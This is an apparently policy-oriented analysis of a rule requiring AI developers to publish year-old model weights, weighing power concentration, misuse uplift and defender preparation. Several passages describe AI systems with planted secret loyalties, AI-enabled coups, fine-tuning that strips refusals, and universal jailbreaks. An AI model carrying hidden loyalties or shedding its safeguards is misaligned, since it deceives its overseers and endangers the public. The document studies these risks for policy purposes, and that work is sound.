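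A developer that had to publish last year's model would keep its newer models, including any it uses only internally. It would also keep its users, data and staff. OpenAI serves around a billion people, most of whom will keep using the app they already have. NTIA notes that developers of closed models learn from user feedback and records of conversations, which open developers generally don't see. Konwinski adds that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and that much of the field's talent works at a few closed laboratories. He concludes that openness alone won't spread power, and he wants a public research body with its own large supply of computing.

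### Who would gain from the release?

The best-known recent defense of open weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that well over 200 companies and organizations signed in July. It claims that open weights create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models. It also warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails or is breached. The signatories want more computing power for startups and researchers, and oppose "premature restrictions" on open models.

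But the letter's signatories don't ask for a legal duty to publish weights. OpenAI and Google signed it while keeping their best models closed. A company can defend its right to publish weights and still oppose any law that requires it to do so.

Many of the signatories would also profit from more open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips, and four of the five companies in Epoch's 71% signed (all but Oracle). A seller gains when a product used with its own becomes cheap, as a printer maker would from free paper. Economists call this commoditizing a complement. NTIA quotes a 2023 news report on why Microsoft would host a free model that might hurt its partner OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesperson said that offering developers a choice would help the company remain the leading cloud platform for AI. Artzi complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that self-interest on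 all sides has taken over the debate.

Critics go further and say that openness can strengthen dominant companies. As NTIA describes the argument, a company publishes a model so that others build on its technology, then benefits from their unpaid improvements and sets the field's standards. The market appears competitive because it has many models, but a few companies still own the computing power. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites the internet as a precedent, where large technology companies grew on open standards and then built closed businesses on them.

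These criticisms are mostly about voluntary openness, in which a company chooses what to give away. A mandate removes that choice, but it would affect companies unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and make money mainly by selling access to their models. Google also sells access, but it owns the most chips and could rent them to people running its competitors' old models. A release law would therefore probably move some power from the independent laboratories to the cloud companies, whose share of computing capacity is already growing. Customers would still gain, because several cloud companies could offer the same published model, while only one company can offer a closed one.

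### Control of information

People increasingly ask AI systems to explain the news, compare policies and draft decisions, so whoever trains those systems can influence what people believe. *Extreme power concentration*, from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, lists several ways this could happen. An AI adviser might slightly favor the company that built it, by design or by accident. A company could run lobbying campaigns personalized for individual legislators. Events might also move so fast that only people with the best AI could follow them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied part of its argument.

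A public model gives people a second opinion that the developer can't alter. Researchers can examine the weights, run millions of tests without asking permission and publish what they find. Suppose a company trained model A to speak well of a merger that the company wanted. Outsiders might discover this after A's release, and a company that expects such scrutiny has more reason not to try. The same applies to what 80,000 Hours calls secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to behave normally while serving a particular person or group. A system with a secret loyalty could help train its successor to share it, so finding one in A would be a reason to suspect the model that followed.

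Under a 12-month rule, though, the merger might be complete before anyone outside the company could examine A. Outsiders might also fail to find a well-hidden loyalty, especially if their best tools are older than the model they are inspecting. And the developer could publish a different version from the one it gives to a government. An auditor with confidential access to the current model could inspect it sooner, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

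Publishing A doesn't change which system people use by default, either. NTIA warns of "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many services rely on one model that they all share its errors and omissions. Having a larger number of open models can reduce this problem, but it could return if one of them became very popular.

### Seizing and holding political control

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can leak plans and workers can strike. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI systems could do such work, a small group might carry out a project that large without persuading anyone else that it was right.

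Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research organization Forethought, develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They identify three dangers: AI workers that are loyal to a leader instead of to the law, secret loyalties, and one group's exclusive access to abilities that would help it seize power, such as superior hacking or strategy. 80,000 Hours describes several routes. Publishing an old model affects each of them differently:

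- **Open loyalty.** A government trains military AI systems to obey its head of state, who then orders them to take over. The systems obey whatever the public can download, so publishing an old model changes almost nothing.
- **Secret loyalty.** A developer plants a hidden loyalty in systems that it sells to the army. If the army's systems descend from a published model, outsiders have some chance of finding it.
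- **Hacking.** A group with a large lead in cyberattack disables the army's systems or takes control of them. Defenders can use an old model to fix the flaws that it is able to find, but not those that only the newest model can find.
- **Overwhelming advantage.** A company has so much more and better AI labor than everyone else that it can outmaneuver a whole government. An old model helps only if it is close enough to the newest, and if its users have enough chips.

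Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments depend on taxes from many workers and firms, so they have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive. 80,000 Hours fears that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the revenue. Published models would let more firms profit from automation, which would spread the tax base somewhat. But they wouldn't restore the bargaining power of workers whom AI had replaced, and they might cause other workers to lose theirs sooner by making automation cheaper.

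Both organizations propose mostly institutional checks rather than relying on the publication of old weights. 80,000 Hours wants developers to share the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. It also recommends audits for secret loyalties, protection for whistleblowers, disclosure of how companies use their models, and data centers in more democracies. Davidson and colleagues also want several independent bodies to have access to powerful capabilities, along with firm rules against using AI to seize power. Both call for access to current models, because a legislature can't match an executive branch whose models are a year newer.

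Publishing old models could also help small groups attack governments. According to *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview will eventually reach open models. Disrupting important digital systems would then take fewer people, and a well-timed disruption could help a small group take power. This is a reasonable worry, but disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it. A group that cuts off a capital's electricity still has to get soldiers and officials, or AI systems doing their jobs, to follow its orders. The more likely result is more sabotage, which insiders who already command troops might exploit.

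80,000 Hours acknowledges that the risk of AI concentrating power is uncertain, since AI may never become powerful enough or existing institutions may adapt. Some concentration could reduce other dangers, because a single developer would have no competitor to race against and fewer people would have access to dangerous capabilities. Measures against one group can also strengthen another. For example, closer government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. A release law would carry some of that risk if officials could decide which companies had to publish on time.

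### Why a fixed delay matters more when progress speeds up

A 12-month delay fixes the age of the published model but not how far it is behind. If the abilities of the best models double every *T* months and the delay is *D* months, the newest model is ahead of the published one by a factor of

2^(D/T).

The first row of the table uses Mozilla's doubling time for task length, and the other rows are hypothetical.

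| Doubling time | Newest model's lead after a 12-month delay | Delay that would keep the lead at 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 4.5 times | 12 months |
| 3 months | 16 times | 6.5 months |
| 1.5 months | 256 times | 3.3 months |

Task length is a crude measure of ability, and a model that can handle tasks 16 times as long doesn't make its owner 16 times as powerful. But the public could fall much further behind without anyone breaking the law. The price limit would also weaken, because it depends on how much better the new model is than the old one.

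The most likely cause of such a speed-up is AI that does AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the first company to automate this research could enter a feedback loop in which each model helps build a better one, and might gain a lasting lead. Outsiders with the published model could try the same thing, but they would start with a weaker model and far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that people who download open-weight models today can use them but can't improve on them the way a frontier laboratory could.

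The feedback loop may be weak, or competitors may start their own within months. In either case, competition between leading companies would check each of them better than a year-old public model could. If one company pulls far ahead, the rule could preserve some balance only if the exclusive period were much shorter, which would give defenders less time to prepare for a more capable model.

### What happened when governments forced companies to share patents?

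Governments have forced companies to share patents, and two well-known studies measured what happened next.

In 1956 the US government settled an antitrust case against the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly. Bell kept its monopoly but had to license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,800 or so patents made up roughly 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and many had nothing to do with telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared them with other owners' patents, matched by age, technology and earlier citations. It counted how often other companies' new patents cited each group, as a sign of how much inventors were building on it.

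Over the first five years, follow-on invention based on Bell's patents rose by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. The researchers found no effect in telecommunications, where Bell still controlled the market and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. A company that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone exchange therefore had few potential buyers.

The other study concerns German patents. The United States confiscated enemy companies' patents during the First World War and later licensed many of them to American firms. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) examined nearly 130,000 chemical patents. It compared narrow fields in which American firms had received German licenses with similar fields in which they had not, before and after the licensing began. American invention rose by about 20% in the licensed fields. The increase took years to appear,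 partly because a patent didn't contain everything a chemist needed to know.

Bell's case is a fairly good guide to who would benefit from delayed release. Companies that use old models in medicine, law or engineering resemble the small firms outside telecommunications. Anyone competing with the frontier laboratories would be more like the makers of telephone equipment, because the laboratories would keep the newest models, the users and the chips.

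The figures for patents don't apply directly to model weights. A patent explains how to make something, and an American chemical company could use that knowledge in its own factory and improve on it. Weights are a finished product. A user can adapt them but can't learn from them exactly how to train a better model, and each extra copy needs more hardware. However, weights are easier to start using. A company with the chips can have a published model working within days, while American chemists spent years learning German methods. This advantage may not last long, because a model can become outdated in a year or two.

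In both cases, the companies had also obtained their patents without expecting to lose control of them. A permanent release law would apply to models that developers haven't trained yet, so developers could respond by investing less. Neither study measured power. Bell shared its patents in 1956 and remained a monopoly until the government broke it up in 1984.

### Economic models of openness rules

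Economists and computer scientists have started to model how developers would respond to rules about openness. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a game between a "generalist", which trains a model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular field and shares the revenue. The generalist chooses how open the model will be, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). If it stays below a legal threshold θ, it pays a penalty *p*. The generalist keeps the model closed whenever

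p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

Here α₀ is the model's quality before the specialist adapts it and α₁ its quality afterward. δ is the share of revenue that the generalist could bargain for with a closed model, ε is the reputational benefit it gets from being open, and *c* is the cost of running the model. The right-hand side is what the generalist loses by complying.

If we set θ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and *c* = 0.01, and ignore the specialist's improvements so that α₀ = α₁, the generalist complies once the penalty reaches 0.67 for a model of quality 1 and 3.35 for a model of quality 5. A fixed fine could therefore lead developers to publish the weights of weak models while the developers of the strongest ones paid the fine and kept theirs closed, which is the opposite of what a law against concentrated power should do. Qiu and colleagues suggest penalties that rise with a model's performance.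 But if the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the generalist doesn't release the model at all.

A well-chosen rule can benefit both the generalist and the specialist when the initial model is weak, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share. If the initial model is strong, the rule can at most move gains from the generalist to the specialist. Someone worried about concentrated power may see that transfer as the purpose of the law.

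The game has only one generalist and one specialist, so it leaves out competition from other developers. It also leaves out misuse, and the generalist chooses openness once, with no exclusive period. Adding a delay would probably reduce the income a developer gives up by complying, since an older model earns less.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate why some companies publish models voluntarily. They found that the immediate benefits covered less than half the immediate costs. To explain the rest, they modeled companies as expecting a later return. Outside developers adapt the open model, and the owner learns from their work and improves its next model, which more developers then adopt.

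If this is right, some of a mandate's benefits could go to the companies it is meant to restrain. But the estimates come from companies that chose to be open, and a mandate would mostly bind companies that didn't. Jamison and Yu also cite Habibi (2025), who found that the incentive to publish may fall as models approach the frontier. So the most powerful companies probably have the least to gain from publishing, and legislators shouldn't expect them to comply out of self-interest.

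### Which kinds of power would the rule reduce?

The rule is most likely to reduce dependence on a single supplier. A customer needs only one adequate model that nobody can take away, and a year-old model will often be adequate. The rule could also plausibly lower prices, especially for routine work, but competition between closed developers already does this to some extent, and cloud companies would keep part of the savings. For control of information, the main benefit is that people could inspect a model, though only after it has already influenced people.

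The rule would probably do very little to stop a small group from seizing or holding political control. That danger comes from being far ahead of everyone else, and a fixed delay lets the leader stay ahead, by a wider margin if progress speeds up. The risk of AI-enabled coups is therefore a weak reason to adopt the rule, even though it is the most serious reason to worry about concentrated power.

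## Does a model become less dangerous as it ages?

Publishing a model usually adds less danger the older it is, because other developers have by then published models that can do the same things. The model itself doesn't become safer with age, and it may become more dangerous for some time after its release as people remove its refusals, train it further and give it better tools. How far a legislator can rely on a model's age depends on the type of attack and the year the developer built the model.

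### Absolute and marginal uplift

Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year. Two would succeed without AI, and ten with model A. The table shows what happens if A and society's defenses stay the same while free substitutes improve.

| Months since A's launch | Successes without AI | With the best free substitute | With model A | Absolute uplift of A | Marginal uplift of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
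| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

If the developer published A on launch day, successful attacks would rise from four a year to ten. Twelve months later, ten attacks would succeed each year even if A stayed unpublished, because attackers would already have something as good. Publishing A then would add no attacks, although A itself would be as dangerous as it was at launch.

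Better defenses, unlike substitutes, reduce absolute uplift. If they cut the number of successes with A from ten to three, A's absolute uplift falls from eight to one, and the uplift of every similar model also falls. A delay that only allows time for substitutes to appear can reduce marginal uplift to zero without making anyone safer.

The zero in the last row is also a slight simplification. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that attackers can combine several models to pool their abilities or get around the safeguards of each. A second model that is no better than the first may therefore still help them.

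### What changes after release

For now, substitutes arrive within months, and defenses may improve too. Outsiders also learn what the model can do, so it is less likely to surprise anyone. That knowledge has limits, though. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A year of public use would provide more evidence than a few weeks of testing, but people who discover a dangerous use have little reason to report it.

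What people can do with a model's weights changes after release, even though the weights stay the same. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes how skilled teams can make a modified model available to unskilled users. Most people lack the expertise and computing power to fine-tune the largest models. But once a professional team has removed the safeguards and republished the modified model, anyone can download it. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

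Developers can make some safeguards last longer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering much better than models patched after training. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* predicts that biological risk will grow as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge becomes public, so an old model connected to a search tool could help someone use research published after it was trained.

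People also get better at using models. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI help, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities. If people learn to use models better, the same weights will help them more.

Large models are also getting easier to run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. A day later, the American company Reflection published the weights of its first open model, Beam (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) claims that Beam needs only a quarter to a third of the computing that many comparable models need to run. Better desktop computers let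 more people run old models too, but efficient new models give attackers substitutes that are easier to run, so an old model adds less to what attackers can already do.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

The best evidence on how much further training can add comes from OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss as an attacker would before publishing it in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the "High" level of OpenAI's safety framework in biology and chemistry or in cyber, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

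*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers imagined a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained one version on biology, with a web browser and data from experts, and another on cybersecurity puzzles.

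The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in the biology tests, three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, because a determined attacker might get around its refusals anyway.

The extra training considerably improved gpt-oss's results in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer and partly because it became more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. On tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It was the most capable open model in biology overall, though on most tests another open model had already matched or nearly matched the ordinary version of gpt-oss.

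Extra training barely improved the model's performance on cyber tasks. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

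These results suggest that fine-tuning helps most where a model refuses requests or lacks a tool, and least where it is bad at long tasks. An attacker may find it hard to turn an old model into a good autonomous hacker by training alone. But the team used fairly simple tools, and its cyber training data contained no real unknown vulnerabilities. Other researchers have had better results with software that tracks progress and splits the work among several agents. Such software can improve long after the weights are released, so a test on release day can understate what the model will eventually be able to do.

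OpenAI's two questions concern absolute danger and marginal danger. gpt-oss passed the first, and OpenAI judged that it added little danger. A retired flagship model might not do as well. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology, and a twelve-month rule would have required it to publish that model's weights in July 2026. Even if an open model had matched it by then, the rule would have forced OpenAI to release a model that it believed could help novices create biological weapons.

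### Trials with people

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, which test scores don't show, by comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. Most of these studies concern biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024 that found no significant uplift, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. But a trial of Anthropic's 2025 models found an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues say that Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

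In Zhang and colleagues' study, 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biology experiments worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some had only the internet, and others also had leading models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Experts had also attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If safeguards on closed models are that weak, publishing the weights removes less protection than it might seem to.

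The largest laboratory trial gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best models of mid-2025. They spent eight weeks in a laboratory attempting tasks that resembled the work of making a virus. Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks.

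The AI group did make somewhat more progress, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis of all the tasks together, success was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest reduction and a large increase. So few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a small effect on completion. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

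One explanation for the difference is that AI is good at answering questions, while laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift figures from written tests directly with those from laboratories. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the notebooks and AI conversations from Hong and colleagues' trial. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing this step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the hands-on work with a plan that could succeed. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task, so a lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had appeared.

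Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

These trials are too old to be a good guide to today's best models, but their age makes them a good guide to the rule, because a twelve-month delay would have required developers to publish the models of mid-2025 by mid-2026. The laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about those models, at least when novices use them. But the rule would also require developers to publish the models of late 2026 in late 2027, and a finding that year-old models were safe to publish in 2026 doesn't show that year-old models will be safe to publish in 2027.

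Both trials compared AI with the internet alone, so they measured absolute uplift. Before a mandated release, a regulator would also need a comparison group using the best open model. If that group did as well as people using the older closed model, publishing the closed model would add little uplift, even if both groups did far better than people without AI.

Organized groups and states, as well as novices, might misuse a model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone attackers mostly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can combine the same help with skills and equipment they already have. States may gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal because they have specialists and advanced laboratories. An aging model may therefore be of little use to a novice but still save an expert group some time.

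### Cyber and biology

Part of a model's cyber risk disappears as it ages. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and customers have installed the fix, the model can no longer exploit it. If defenders search the same software first with newer models, an old model will have fewer flaws left to find. But people keep writing new software, and many are slow to update what they have. The old model's general hacking skill still works against both, so its danger depends largely on how quickly people patch.

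There is much less evidence about how AI helps human hackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents to attempt puzzles from a national competition. With one participant and no comparison group, the study can't show how much the agents helped. Help for novices may matter less in hacking than in biology, because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, while a person has to do the physical work in a biology laboratory. Tests of models working alone are therefore more informative about cyber risk than about biological risk.

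A method for making a dangerous virus can't be patched like a software flaw, so it will work as well in five years as it does today unless someone makes the ingredients harder to get or protects people from the virus. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk, but that eliminating it would take far more advanced biological defenses. Until then, an old model's marginal uplift can fall to zero as substitutes become available, but its absolute uplift won't decline just because time passes.

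### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the debate its usual method for judging open models. They thought researchers often disagreed because each had studied a different part of the problem. One might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, and another might reply that the same information is on the internet. Their framework has six steps:

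1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk to this.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

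They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use AI as well, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already caused clear harm there, since users could adapt them to depict a specific person and run them on a phone or laptop.

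The case of sexual images shows that an old model can remain harmful for years. Newer models don't help the people in these images, because the old ones are good enough to make them and nobody can withdraw those models. The conclusion about cyber risk now looks weaker. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Anthropic's Mythos Preview results in 2026 put the second assumption in serious doubt.

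Kapoor and colleagues don't claim their framework is enough to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits that would have to be weighed against the added risk, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The second limit matters more for a mandate than for voluntary release, because a developer uneasy about its model could no longer keep it closed without a reason the law accepts.

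### Does each release excuse the next?

Every release can look harmless compared with existing models while the total risk keeps rising. If twelve developers each publish a model that increases successful attacks by 5%, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but together they increase attacks by about 80%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope and says that open-weight releases shouldn't depend on comparisons with earlier ones, because nobody can withdraw a model if the total risk proves too high.

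Recent releases fit this pattern. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that this baseline keeps changing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similar models within weeks without comparable tests. Thinking Machines later compared its Inkling models with the open models available by then. In October 2026 Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control, a rating which means that Beam added nothing material "relative to comparable open-weight models".

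Reflection considers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, among other models, comparable in performance. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks it was given, and Z.ai had published no safety framework for it. (Z.ai has since helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues.) A careful developer that compares its model with those already available may therefore be accepting a careless developer's standard.

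The total danger from open models has clearly risen. In August 2025, every model in OpenAI's tests failed the simulated network attacks unless it had hints. Since then, the open model Kimi K3 has completed AISI's simulated network attack once. The tests differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

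Keeping a model closed doesn't help if attackers already have another that is just as good, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits. This common argument is correct for a single decision when the substitute is equivalent, and it is the best argument for publishing an old model that open ones have overtaken.

The reply works less well as a general policy. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with only about three to ten frontier developers, each is responsible for a significant share of the total risk, between a tenth and a third on a simple calculation. The post also objects that developers should be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that this reasoning makes it normal not to. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that one careless company could cause many others to lower their standards at once. It also disputes that total risk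 stays the same when a company copies a competitor's lower standards. Accidents such as bad medical advice probably increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm even if its model is no more capable than the first company's.

A better answer to the small-steps objection is to set a fixed limit on tolerable risk before measuring what each model adds, as the *International AI Safety Report* argues companies or regulators should do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers sometimes compare a new model with a world without modern AI and sometimes with the most dangerous models already available. If they reported both comparisons, readers could see each small addition alongside the total. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time.

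A fixed limit can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that exceeds it. Once that happens, a government that enforces the limit at home keeps domestic models closed while attackers download the foreign one. The government may then see little point in preventing companies from publishing models above the limit, but it could still reasonably decline to force them to publish.

Supporters of open models also question whether more capable models must lead to more harm. AI Frontiers points out that much of society's protection lies outside the model, with social media platforms that moderate content, security companies that fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic DNA that control what people can buy. These protections are why absolute uplift can fall, but they aren't a reason to publish weights unless they improve as fast as the models do.

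A release law could make the small-steps problem worse by raising the baseline. In the numerical example, suppose a six-month rule forces the developer to publish A. The best free model now allows ten successful attacks instead of seven. A competitor releasing an equally capable model would have added three attacks the day before, but can now correctly say that it adds none. Under a twelve-month rule, A's release wouldn't change the baseline, because open models would already have matched A. A delay shorter than the time open models take to catch up therefore releases one model early and gives every other developer an excuse to publish equally capable ones.

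I would be cautious about relying on either test alone.

### Old weights and current models

Publishing an old model's weights may also put the developer's newer models at risk. Developers rarely build a new model from scratch, so it may share training data, methods or even a base model with the previous one. Someone who studies the old weights may find ways around the safeguards that also work on the current model, or learn enough about the current model's design to copy it more closely.

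Tse and colleagues describe a similar problem among open models. Many applications built on the same few models share the same flaws and can all fail in the same way. One company's successive models probably share some flaws too, though how much depends on what the company changed.

Publishing the weights may add only a modest risk to safeguards, because attackers are already good at bypassing them without the weights. According to The Next Web, the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Publication would also let honest researchers find flaws that the published model shares with the developer's current one. The developer could then fix them in the current model, though not in the published copies.

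The developer could reduce the risk further by attacking the old model before its release date and checking whether any successful attacks also work on the new one. The risk also depends on the length and form of the delay. A successor rule would release the old weights when the two models are likely to have most in common. A fixed delay spanning several generations would give the developer more time to change what the old and new models share.

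## What can defenders do with the time that a delay buys?

Delaying the release of a model's weights only postpones attacks unless software makers, utilities and health agencies use the time after launch to prepare. AI has made it quick to find flaws in software, but people still need weeks or months to write and install the fixes, and years to replace some systems. Defenders would often gain more from speeding up this work than from a longer delay.

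### Adaptation periods

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this limited time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner prefers using the delay to prepare defences over trying to permanently stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Training the best model costs more every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from terrorists permanently would therefore have to monitor more and more people, and the monitoring would become less and less effective.

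*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines societal adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. Adaptation therefore lowers a model's absolute uplift, which the arrival of substitutes does not.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery, and adding the newest models' abilities to common security software before attackers have them. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks, and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. She offers these suggestions as a rough sketch by a non-expert. The measures would take very different lengths of time. A government can buy masks within months, but scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for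 decades.

The buffer can be lengthened by making the capability public later or by anticipating it sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said that its Deep Research tool was close to giving such help. An agency that acted on that warning would have started preparing well before any exclusive period.

The buffer ends when anyone publishes a comparable model, so a release law can shorten it but not lengthen it. The law shortens it if the exclusive period is shorter than the diffusion lag. Defenders get more time than if the developer published on launch day, but no more than if the developer kept the model closed. The law could still help them by fixing the release date in advance and requiring the developer to give them early access.

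Some people argue that defenders will always be ahead because they can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But a hospital only benefits if it buys the newer tool and installs what it recommends. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would end the defenders' buffer before anyone noticed.

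### How long should a software flaw stay secret?

People who find security flaws in software face a smaller version of the same problem when they decide how long to wait between telling the maker and telling the public. Publishing too early lets attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, while waiting too long leaves users exposed to anyone else who discovers it and gives the maker little reason to hurry.

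Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu worked out in 2008 which delay in disclosing a software flaw is best for society as a whole. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats a defender-first window as the same problem with two changes. An attacker obtains a comparable model instead of a stranger rediscovering the flaw, and selected defenders deploy their protections instead of the maker issuing a patch.

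The comparison supports a fixed release date, since a deadline gives defenders a reason to act. But a software flaw usually has one maker who can fix it, while a model can find flaws in thousands of products whose makers don't know they're affected. It can also find flaws in software nobody has written yet.

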